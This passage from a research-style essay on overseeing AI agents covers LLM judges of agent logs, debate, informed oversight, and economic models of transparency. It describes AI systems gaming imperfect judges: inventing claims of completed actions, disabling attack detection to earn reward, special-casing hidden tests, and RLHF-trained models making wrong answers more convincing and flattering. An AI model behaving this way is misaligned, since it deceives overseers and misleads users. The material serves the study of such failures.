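The judge sometimes failed even with the full record. In a later run, Mohammadi showed it all the steps but asked only whether the reply was acceptable. The difference between faulty runs and their twins was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when the judge had to check each step. Another type of fault added an invented promise to the reply, such as a claim, unsupported by the record, to have cancelled a subscription. The step-checking judge caught one of the four invented sentences all 8 times, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 cases.

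Natural mistakes were harder for the judge to catch than inserted ones. Mohammadi had the same model act as the support agent for 60 requests, and an automatic checker found faults in 13 of the runs. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13. The 7 it missed all ended early with a reply that sounded like a resolution.

### One bad step in a hundred

Even an accurate judge raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a log has 100 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge classifies each step correctly with probability 0.95. On average, it flags 0.95 bad steps and 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 good ones, so a flagged step has only about a 16% chance of being the bad one. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a 100-step log with no errors would get no flags only about once in 170 attempts.

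More generally, if *k* of *n* steps are wrong and the judge has accuracy *q* on every step, the ratio of false alarms to true ones is

(*n* − *k*)(1 − *q*) / (*kq*).

If one step in 100 is an error, the judge must be 99% accurate for half of the steps it flags to be real errors. If one step in 1,000 is an error, it must be 99.9% accurate. For comparison, the experts in Fan and colleagues' study agreed with each other on 89.1% of steps.

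This problem is less serious when errors are common. In the failed attempts that Fan and colleagues studied, 32% to 65% of steps were wrong, depending on the group of tasks, partly because they also counted later steps that depended on an error as wrong. The problem is most serious for a capable agent whose log is sound except for one bad decision.

The same arithmetic applies to whole runs. Mohammadi's judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but with so few runs its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if one real run in 20 were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

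Checking the flagged steps again would help a lot if the second check were independent. In the example with 100 steps, a second check at the same accuracy would leave 0.90 true alarms and 0.25 false ones per log. But a model that rereads its own work tends to repeat its mistakes. Mohammadi ran the judge three times on each trajectory and took the majority verdict, which tripled the time and produced no measurable gain. The majority verdict missed 42 of the invented promises, and the judge had missed 32 of those in all three runs. A different kind of check, such as running the code, is more likely to catch what the first one missed.

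### Errors that depend on the trajectory

A trainer who knows her judge's error rates can correct for them, at least on average. Let *s* be the share of successes the judge accepts and *t* the share of failures it rejects, both measured on a sample that people have labelled. If the judge accepts a share *p* of an agent's runs, the corrected estimate of the agent's success rate is

(*p* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

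This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new agent's runs. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, calculate what happens otherwise. If the agent's true success rate is θ, and the judge's rates on its runs are *s*′ and *t*′, the corrected estimate is off by

[θ(*s*′ − *s*) + (1 − θ)(*t* − *t*′)] / (*s* + *t* − 1).

For example, suppose *s* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.9. One agent succeeds 60% of the time but works in long, winding runs, and the judge accepts only 60% of its successes. The judge accepts 40% of this agent's runs overall, which gives a corrected success rate of 43%. Another agent succeeds 50% of the time in short runs, which the judge judges as accurately as it judged the sample. Its corrected rate is therefore 50%, which is right, but it ranks above the first agent even though it succeeds less often.

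A judge can plausibly be much more accurate on some runs than on others. Ameur and colleagues quote an earlier analysis in which three older judges on web tasks accepted 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. They did not repeat the analysis, and they warn that length alone may not explain the difference.

Their remedy is to have people label a random sample of each agent's runs. The trainer first predicts the outcome of every run from the judge's verdict and features such as the run's length. For each run a person checked, she then adds to the prediction the human label minus the prediction, divided by the chance that the run would be checked. The average over all runs is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. In a simulated comparison of four agents, the standard correction was off by up to 0.245 and never ranked the agents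 correctly in 250 attempts, while random checks kept the bias below 0.003.

Asking a judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict does not always improve accuracy. If the judge is right less than half the time on some type of trajectory, repetition makes the majority verdict more likely to be wrong.

Randomly checking the judge's verdicts corrects their average, which is enough to compare two agents. But most individual verdicts stay uncorrected, so a trainer who rewards each attempt separately still relies on verdicts that contain the judge's systematic errors.

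### Informed oversight

All these remedies use human labels as the standard. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed a harder version of the problem, which he calls informed oversight. In this version, the agent has learned things that its human overseer has not, so the overseer needs a way to find out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is.

One example is an agent that defends a computer network. The overseer can record every bit that crosses the network and still have little idea whether anyone is attacking it, because she may not understand the traffic. If she gives a high reward whenever there seems to have been no attack, the agent could earn it by disabling whatever would have revealed one.

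*Informed oversight*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, puts this more formally. An agent produces an output *y* and receives a reward *B*(*y*) from an overseer who cares about its true value *U*(*y*). The agent has the right incentive if *B*(*y*) estimates *U*(*y*) well enough that the agent could not predict the errors. An overseer may fail to estimate *U*(*y*) that well even if she is more capable than the agent overall, because the agent may have worked out something about *y* that she has not.

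Suppose the agent fills in part of a Sudoku puzzle, and the overseer wants entries that belong to some complete solution. She can solve the puzzle herself, but she may arrive at a different solution and still not know whether the agent's entries belong to one. If the agent also gives her its complete solution, she can check it in a minute and so judge the entries.

The entry's other main example is a picture of a cat that may contain a hidden coded message. Someone who knows the code can prove that a message is there, but no comparably short proof exists that a picture has no message. An honest agent can therefore justify its Sudoku entries but not its picture. A commenter on the entry says that realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides, and asks how an overseer can get the arguments against an action.

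The overseer could give a low reward to anything she doesn't understand. This may be safe, but it rules out actions that work for reasons nobody has yet discovered. She could instead approve actions because similar ones worked before, but then she would also approve actions that only appeared to work. Asking the agent for an explanation helps when a short justification exists, as in the Sudoku example. But the agent's knowledge may consist of complicated patterns learned from a large amount of training data, which an explanation may not convey.

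Better oversight also costs money. If judging an attempt costs ten times as much as making one, a trainer must judge fewer than one in ten attempts to spend less on judging them than on making them.

### Smaller questions and written critiques

A judge can reach a better verdict from the same evidence when asked several easy questions instead of one hard one. Mohammadi's later experiment measured this directly by showing the judge the same steps with two different instructions. In one type of fault, the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. The judge caught 6 of 50 such faults when asked about the reply, and all 50 when told to check each step.

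Christiano has proposed taking this much further, in a method called iterated amplification. A person divides a hard question among several copies of an AI system and combines their answers. Together they can judge more than the person could alone, so they can oversee the training of the next system. For instance, a trainer could have ten copies each read a hundred steps of a thousand-step log and an eleventh compare their notes.

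The approach depends on whether the question can be split into parts that can be judged separately. In the earlier example of a module rewritten at step 400, the copy that reads steps 301 to 400 can't judge the rewrite because it doesn't see the later steps. Wang and colleagues divided their tasks into subgoals, but after trying many designs for the judge, they gave it the whole trajectory at once. Only the GPT-5.6 models could accept that many screenshots in one request.

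The trainer can also give the judge a written critique, in which another model points out possible faults. This can save the judge time, because finding a bug may take hours, while confirming that a program crashes on a particular input takes seconds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which critiques helped people find flaws in model-written summaries and code. The critics also reported problems that did not exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether critics will keep up as models improve.

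### Debate in theory

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides which of them is right. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for AI safety in 2018 and supported the idea with a result from complexity theory. In their analysis, the judge's computing time can grow only polynomially with the length of the question. She can settle the problems in the class NP, whose answers are easy to check once found, if one expert hands her a proof. A debate between two perfect players lets her settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP.

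A game like chess shows how debate extends what a judge can check. To confirm alone that White can force a win within 50 moves, the judge would have to consider every possible reply by Black at every turn. In a debate, one debater plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. With perfect play on both sides, White wins within 50 moves if and only if the claim is true.

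A debate could shorten a long log in a similar way. Suppose one debater claims that a 1,000-step calculation is correct and states the intermediate result after step 500. The opponent says which half contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check.

But perfect play may require an infeasible amount of computation. Elasky and colleagues cite a later design, doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only polynomial computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more.

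The main objection to debate concerns obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may be able to construct a long argument in which every step looks plausible and one is wrong, but neither debater can tell which. The procedure for shortening a log then fails, because the opponent has to guess which half contains the error. In an argument of 1,000 steps, the opponent would have to guess correctly about ten times in a row to reach the bad step, which happens about once in a thousand attempts. Otherwise, the judge examines a sound step. The judge also can't rely on the opponent's claim that the argument must be wrong somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a valid argument.

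The rigged securities in Arora and colleagues' model have a similar structure, since buyers can read every document and still be unable to find the tampering. Prover-estimator debate, a newer design, is meant to reduce the risk from obfuscated arguments, but the experiments below did not test it.

### Debate in experiments

In many early debate experiments, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Debate often helped, but partly because the debaters quoted the text, which made up for some of the judge's missing observations. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too.

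Elasky and colleagues let the judge see both the problem and the proposed answer, which makes their experiment a better test of evaluation. A stronger model proposes an answer and argues for it. In the debate version, a critic based on the same model also says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, in percentage points:

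| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming problems | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming problems | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Abstract grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Abstract grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but was still statistically significant. The small changes for gpt-oss and Qwen3-4B were not significant. Where debate helped, it did so mostly by reducing the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 points.

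Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just noting it. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate failed. In those pairings, the judges checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken. The explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, and the experiment used single answers instead of long trajectories.

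A single critique gave most of the benefit, and letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference. Using one critique requires few resources, and a trainer can test beforehand whether her critic outperforms her judge.

Other experiments also found that the benefit depends on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement together, step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreed line of reasoning than to decide between two skilled opponents.

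*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for what judges believed before the debate, because debate would otherwise seem effective when a judge already knew the answer. People corrected their judgements, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. A trainer who replaces human judges with a cheaper model may therefore lose some of the benefit of debate.

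## How rewarding visible actions can favour what looks right

Nobody had optimised the runs in these tests for the judge's scores. When a trainer uses those scores as the reward, the learner shifts towards whatever the judge scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Economists have described a similar problem with human experts who know someone is watching their actions.

### An expert with a reputation to protect

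Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, models an expert who has private evidence about which of two actions is right. Neither he nor his principal knows how able he is. After he acts, the principal sees the consequence, meaning whether he was right, and she may also see which action he took. His payoff is the probability she then assigns to his being able, as it might be if his next job depended on her opinion.

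Prat's abstract numerical example can be applied to a fund manager who must hold either a technology share or a bank share. Each is equally likely to do better. The investor gains 1 if the manager holds the better share and nothing otherwise. Half of all managers are good. A good manager's research always points to the technology share when that share will do better, but is no better than a coin toss when the bank share will do better. A bad manager's research is always no better than a coin toss.

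Suppose the investor learns only whether the manager held the better share. If managers follow their research, good ones are right 3/4 of the time and bad ones are right half the time, so her expected payoff is 5/8. A success raises her belief that he is good from 1/2 to 3/5, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. (Prat gives 2/5 for a failure, which seems to be a slip.) He can impress her only by being right, so he follows his research.

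Now suppose she also sees which share he held. If she expects him to follow his research, her belief that he is good will be:

| | Technology share did better | Bank share did better |
|---|---|---|
| He held the technology share | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| He held the bank share | 0 | 1/2 |

Holding the technology share never makes a manager look worse than holding the bank share, and sometimes makes him look better, because only good managers can predict better than chance when it will win. A manager whose research points to the bank share can expect a reputation of 1/3 if he holds it and 5/9 if he holds the technology share, so he ignores his research. Prat proves that no equilibrium exists in which the manager's research affects his choice. The investor's expected payoff falls to 1/2, and she learns nothing about his ability.

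### Why seeing consequences helps

The damage depends on how strongly one of the choices suggests ability. If a good manager's research also pointed to the bank share at least three times in four when that share was going to win, managers could follow their research even if the investor saw their holdings. She would then gain by looking, since she would earn the same return and learn more about their ability. Prat finds that a promise not to look is worthwhile only when looking would make the manager disregard his research. Once he has acted, though, she always gains by looking.

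Only the risk of being found wrong deters the expert from conforming. Suppose a good manager's research points to the bank share four times in five when that share will do better, and the investor always sees which share he holds. If she never learns which share did better, a manager whose research favours the bank share expects a reputation of 0.44 for holding it and 0.55 for holding the technology share, so he conforms and holds the technology share. If she always learns the outcome, he expects only 0.39 from conforming. He follows his research if she learns the outcome at least about 66% of the time.

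Prat concludes that a principal who can easily see consequences can safely see more of the actions too, and that decisions should stay private until their results are visible. He notes that more than 30 countries have open-government codes, and that all of them allow some secrecy while a decision is in progress. He also cites a 1992 study in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors monitored the pension funds' strategies closely. This result fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

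People are more tempted to conform when expectations about the right answer are strong. If everyone gives the technology share a 60% chance of winning instead of 50%, the manager in the last example conforms even when the investor always learns the outcome. He is then right 60% of the time, but would have been right 71% of the time if he had followed his research. *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that when such expectations are strong enough, the principal never does best by observing both the action and its consequences. She should observe only one of them, and if she benefits from seeing the consequences, she does better to see them alone.

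They also show that seeing consequences can do harm when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a town has a 10% chance of a flood. Evacuating causes a loss of 1, and failing to evacuate before a flood causes a loss of 20. The town should evacuate, because staying causes an average loss of 2. But an adviser who wants events to prove him right will predict no flood, because that prediction has a 90% chance of being correct.

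### A trainer can commit to ignoring the steps

More information about the agent never hurts Holmström's principal, because she fixes a payment rule before the agent acts and can give a signal no weight if using it would do harm. This is consistent with Prat's result because Prat's principal cannot make pay depend on what happens. The expert's reward is her opinion of him, and she cannot credibly promise to ignore evidence she has when forming that opinion, so she can protect herself only by not having the evidence.

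A trainer is in Holmström's position. She can give the learner a reward of 1 for picking the better share and 0 for picking the worse one, using a program that ignores which share it was. The learner then does best by following its research, which makes it right 5/8 of the time, even though the log shows every choice. She can keep the log and search it for dangerous behaviour without affecting the reward.

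This commitment takes some discipline. Suppose she trains ten versions of a model on results alone, reads their logs, and releases the one whose work looks most professional. She has then selected for appearance, though choosing once among ten versions exerts much less pressure than thousands of training updates.

The commitment also requires a measure of the result that does not depend on anyone's impression of the work. Prat describes an earlier model by Prendergast in which the principal can tie pay to the agent's report but can check it only against her own rough information. The agent has some idea of what she believes, so he shades his report towards it. She may do better to pay him the same whatever he reports, which makes him honest but gives him no reason to make more than the minimum effort. A trainer who relies on raters because she has no tests or known answers faces a similar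 difficulty.

### Whether judges can ignore appearances

People find it harder to ignore irrelevant details than a program does, since a program responds only to what its code reads. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people formed preferences on the spot from contextual cues. In two sets of ratings used for RLHF, they found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. These findings cast doubt on the idea that raters apply a fixed standard and disregard everything else, though they do not establish that polished work swayed the raters.

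*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. A reward model fitted to such choices can acquire the same bias, and training language models against these reward models sometimes made their answers more agreeable and less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering.

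The trainer could restore her commitment to ignore the steps by hiding them from the judge. But although the steps can mislead the judge, the judge may also need them to tell whether the attempt succeeded, as in the computer-use test described earlier.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of training models on approximations of human judgement. They used Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, which are now very old.

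In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The argument corresponds to the visible method, and the correctness of the answer corresponds to the result. There were two versions of the reward, one from a model trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other from a general reward model trained on public votes between chatbot responses.

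In the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the raters, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A program counted as correct only if it passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests.

Wen and colleagues then had people judge 250 questions for each task, before and after training. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The columns on wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

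| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Raters spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But incorrect programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

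Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute about the reading experiment

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious problems with the set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward arguments for sounding plausible but not check whether they were true. The software also cut the passage the learner read to about 482 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened examples as lacking the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the learner ended up answering with the same letter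 about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer learner, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. When the learner and the reward model both had the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When the researchers reintroduced the gaps in information but kept the other changes, the learner learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model.

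Wen and colleagues defended both choices in a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with a version of their findings. They pointed out that popular training software often shortens texts, and said that withholding the passage imitated raters who have no time to check a long article.

That is a fair description of hurried raters, but it makes the reading experiment weak evidence about judges who have the full record and cannot evaluate it. A reward model without access to the story is missing an observation, much like Lang and colleagues' rater, who sees only part of the log. The corrected run suggests that when both sides have enough information, being right can be an easier way to earn the reward than sounding right.

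The programming result is better evidence that raters failed to evaluate the work, because they had the whole program and could run it. But Chandna and colleagues found that the training software truncated roughly a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in released systems trained on user feedback.

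### Ratings before and after the consequences

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found the same gap between approval and honesty. It measured four kinds of misleading language, including vague qualifiers and true statements chosen to give a false impression. On a test of shopping advice, training on feedback raised the share of responses with the top rating to over 80%, but all four kinds became more common. On political questions, vague qualifiers increased by around 9.8% and empty rhetoric by around 6.1%.

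Prat's argument about consequences suggests a remedy, which is to delay the rating until the rater knows what happened. *RLHS* tried this with shopping assistants. The assistant could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. In ordinary feedback training, a simulated customer rated the conversation immediately. In the alternative, the customer first made a decision and learned whether any product they bought met their requirement. Two hundred people then tried assistants trained in these two ways:

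| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Immediate ratings did not distinguish the two assistants, but the one trained on those ratings left the average customer worse off than if they had bought nothing.

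The outcomes in training were simulated, and simulations can be wrong. *RLHS* argues that these errors do not reward deception as long as the assistant's claims to the customer cannot influence the simulation. But a purchase with one stated requirement is much easier to simulate than the effect of a rewritten software module on maintenance two years later. *RLHS* acknowledges that complex chains of events will need more elaborate methods.

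### Experts who must explain themselves

Prat's expert imitates what an able expert would probably do. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that experts also change their behaviour when public oversight requires them to justify it to non-experts. In Nguyen's view, many of their real reasons make sense only to other experts, so they are under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts will accept, and this distorts what they say and do. A skilled paediatrician, for instance, may see at a glance that a baby is ill, using a mixture of cues that she could not put into a tidy argument.

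Nguyen describes several degrees of distortion. Under "deception", the expert acts as she would have anyway and invents an acceptable reason. Under "limitation", she takes only actions that she can justify publicly, but uses her own judgement to choose among them. Under "guidance", she starts to pursue the public standard itself. Nguyen's examples include the National Endowment for the Arts, which members of Congress criticised because the plays it funded had sold poorly. An official under limitation would exclude plays unlikely to sell well and fund those he thought best among the others. Under guidance, he would fund the plays likely to sell the most tickets.

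Rewards for recorded steps can differ in the same way. A penalty for editing a file without reading it rules out some runs but leaves the learner free to choose among the rest. A bonus for every step that a judge finds convincing is more likely to distort the learner's method, because it makes convincing steps a goal in themselves.

Nguyen considers examining an expert's reasoning more intrusive than examining the results, but measuring results can also distort expert work if only experts can recognise a good result. He cites American government reports that assess countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty will have fewer convictions, so it will appear to be failing.

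One objection is that an expert's intuitions may be worse than the reasons that replace them. Nguyen cites Selinger and Crease, who criticised the theory of skill he relies on for overlooking experts' biases. A doctor who is certain but cannot explain why could be drawing on long experience or on prejudice, and requiring reasons would restrain both. Nguyen largely accepts this. He argues that openness exposes bias and corruption but also restricts skill, and that outsiders often cannot tell whether they are restricting skill or curbing bias and corruption.

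The objection is at least as strong for a learner, because its unexplained choices may reflect a quirk of its training data. Nguyen's argument therefore gives a trainer reason to suspect that she is losing something valuable, but does not show how much. In a short summary of the paper, Nguyen writes that openness would be fine if outsiders were perfectly good judges, which corresponds to ρ = 1 in the two-task model.

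### Two separate harms

A judge who favours familiar-looking work can cause two kinds of harm. The learner may abandon good methods that look strange, and it may adopt bad methods that look right. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a learner can approach a task in three ways:

| Method | Attempts that succeed | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 80% | 0.5 |
| Standard | 60% | 0.7 |
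| Imitation of good work | 30% | 0.8 |

Training on the judge's scores favours the imitation, which succeeds only 30% of the time. If the trainer teaches the judge to recognise the imitation, the learner switches to the standard method and success rises to 60%. The learner still does not use the unfamiliar method, which would succeed 80% of the time.

A more suspicious judge can reduce one harm but increase the other, like the overseer who gives a low reward to anything she doesn't understand.

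The harms also differ in how easily a trainer can detect them. If the learner adopts the imitation, the judge's scores rise while the true success rate falls, so the trainer can find the problem by checking a sample of results. If the learner abandons the unfamiliar method, nothing looks wrong, because the success rate may even be rising and the later logs contain few or no attempts at that method from which she could learn what she is missing.

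Wen and colleagues, *Machine Bullshit* and *RLHS* all measured bad work that people approved of. None of them counted good methods that training had eliminated, so the case for that harm rests mainly on Prat's theory and Nguyen's examples. On tasks with known answers, a trainer could look for this harm by training one copy of a model on a judge's scores for its steps and another on results alone. The trainer could then check whether the second copy more often succeeds with methods that the judge scores low.

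## Learning which steps were good from results alone

A trainer who distrusts her judge can stop scoring steps and score only results. The log is still useful to her. Suppose she has three attempts and no idea whether any action in them was sensible, but she can tell which attempts succeeded:

| Actions in the attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| B and C | 0 |
| A and C | 1 |

If each score is the sum of the values of the two actions, then A + B = 1, B + C = 0 and A + C = 1. The only solution is A = 1, B = 0 and C = 0. She has found the good action without understanding what it does. Without the log, she would know only that two of the three attempts succeeded.

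Working out which steps caused a result is called credit assignment. REINFORCE does this crudely, by giving every action the whole score of its attempt. A then averages 1, while B and C average ½ each because each was used in one attempt that succeeded thanks to A. REINFORCE also needs the log, to identify which actions to make more likely.

### Fitting step rewards to totals

The same idea works for long attempts, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved. The trainer has *n* recorded attempts of *H* steps, each with a total score *R*. From a set of *N* candidate reward functions, she picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. That is, she minimises the sum over all attempts of

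(*r*(*s*₁,*a*₁) + … + *r*(*s*_H,*a*_H) − *R*)².

In this procedure, the learner fits a function to half of her data, uses it to fill in step rewards for the other half, and then runs any standard algorithm that requires step rewards.

Let *J*(π) be the true average total of a policy π, and *Ĵ*(π) its average total according to the fitted rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

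|*Ĵ*(π) − *J*(π)| ≤ *c* · √(*H*³ · *C* · ln(*N*/δ) / *n*).

Here *c* is a constant that does not depend on the problem. Since *n* is under the square root, halving the error takes four times as many attempts. Doubling the length of the attempts takes eight times as many for the same error. The logarithm accounts for choosing among many candidate reward functions, and it grows slowly. Going from a thousand candidates to a million roughly doubles it if δ is not tiny. The coverage measure *C* is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often π takes that action in that state and how often the policy that produced the data did.

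The bound is more useful for showing how data needs grow than for predicting the number of attempts needed. With 10 steps, *C* = 5, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and a target error of 0.1, it gives about 8.4 million attempts multiplied by *c*².

### Why covering single steps is enough

The fitted rewards match the totals of recorded attempts, but the trainer wants to use them on a new policy, which will make different attempts. Jia and colleagues show that her data need to cover the single steps the new policy takes, as measured by *C*, rather than every whole attempt it might make. Covering every whole attempt would be impractical for long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, earlier choices do not affect the state, and the data come from a policy that tosses a coin every time. A new policy that always takes the first option makes the same attempt every time, and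 the coin-tosser makes that attempt about once in a million tries. But the new policy takes each single step only twice as often as the coin-tosser, so *C* is 2.

Judging individual steps from total results is hard because errors in the fitted rewards can cancel. The rewards might overrate the first half of an attempt by 0.3, underrate the second half by 0.3, and still match the total. A new policy could then combine that first half with a different second half that is rated correctly, and the whole attempt would be overrated by 0.3.

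The proof uses the Markov property to rule this out: what happens after a state does not depend on how the attempt got there. Suppose attempts reach some state by two routes and leave it by two. The data will contain all four combinations. If the total error is close to zero in all four, the two routes in must have nearly the same error, and the two routes out must both have nearly the negative of that error. Any new combination of these routes therefore also has a small total error. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most *C* times as often as they occur there.

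Even if this argument holds, many of the individual step rewards can be wrong. The fitted function could overrate both routes in by 0.3 and underrate both routes out by 0.3, and every total would still be right. The trainer would then rank policies correctly, which is enough for training, but the step rewards would not reliably show whether step 12 was a good idea.

Training might produce any of a large set of policies, so the data have to cover all of them. Jia and colleagues also give a cautious version that needs the data to cover only the best policy. It keeps every model of the task that fits the data about equally well, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

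### Advantages as step rewards

A trainer who can restart the learner from a saved state has another option. Take any policy μ. Let *V*(*s*) be the average total it collects from state *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*,*a*) the average if it first takes action *a* and then continues as usual. The advantage of the action is

*A*(*s*,*a*) = *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*),

or how much better the action is than what μ normally does there. She can estimate it by running μ many times with and without the action and scoring only the results, as with the chess engine's sacrifice.

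Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy μ, even a bad one, can serve as step rewards. On average, the advantage of a step equals its true reward, plus *V* at the next state, minus *V* at the current one. Over a whole attempt, all the *V* terms cancel except the first, which leaves the true total minus *J*(μ). Since *J*(μ) does not depend on the learner, the policy that collects the most advantage also has the highest true return.

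*Q* itself lacks this property, although developers have often used it in this role. The numbers in the next table come from Jia and colleagues' counterexample, but the labels are invented. An agent either rewrites a module or patches it, then tests the result carefully or carelessly. Under the policy μ, the agent rewrites the module, and it would test carelessly after either choice.

| Attempt | True total | Sum of *Q* | Sum of advantages |
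|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite, test carefully | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite, test carelessly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch, test carefully | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 |
| Patch, test carelessly | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

*Q* counts the later reward again at each step, so a learner rewarded with *Q* patches and tests carefully, and loses a third of the achievable score. The advantages rank all four attempts correctly.

An advantage is easy to misread on its own because it describes how an action works out under a particular policy, not whether the action was right. Patching has an advantage of ½ and rewriting has an advantage of 0, even though the best attempt starts with a rewrite. Patching looks better only because the policy μ would test the rewrite carelessly.

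The theorem also does not cover how much data the estimates need. If μ almost never succeeds, nearly every run scores 0, and the trainer needs a great many runs to see any difference between actions.

### What breaks when an assumption fails

These results need true scores for the attempts, totals that are sums of step values, a set of candidates that includes the true reward function, and coverage. The toy example shows what happens without each of them:

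| Problem | Scores for AB, BC, AC | Best-fitting values of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A faulty test passes the BC attempt | 1, 1, 1 | ½, ½, ½ |
| Success requires both A and B | 1, 0, 0 | ½, ½, −½ |
| Every candidate gives A and B the same value | 1, 0, 1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| The log contains only AB attempts | 1 | Any A and B that sum to 1 |

Random scoring errors average out over many attempts, but consistent ones do not. If code that special-cases the hidden tests always passes them, a model fitted to the scores will credit the step that wrote the special case.

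The problem in the third row is harder to notice because the fitted values reproduce all three scores exactly. But for a new attempt with A alone, they predict half a success, when it would actually fail. Proofs and long calculations can have the same problem, because one bad step can ruin the result. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each correct 99% of the time. On average 99 of the steps are correct, but all 100 are correct only 37% of the time. A learner rewarded for the sum of the step values may settle for work that is useless even though most of its steps are correct.

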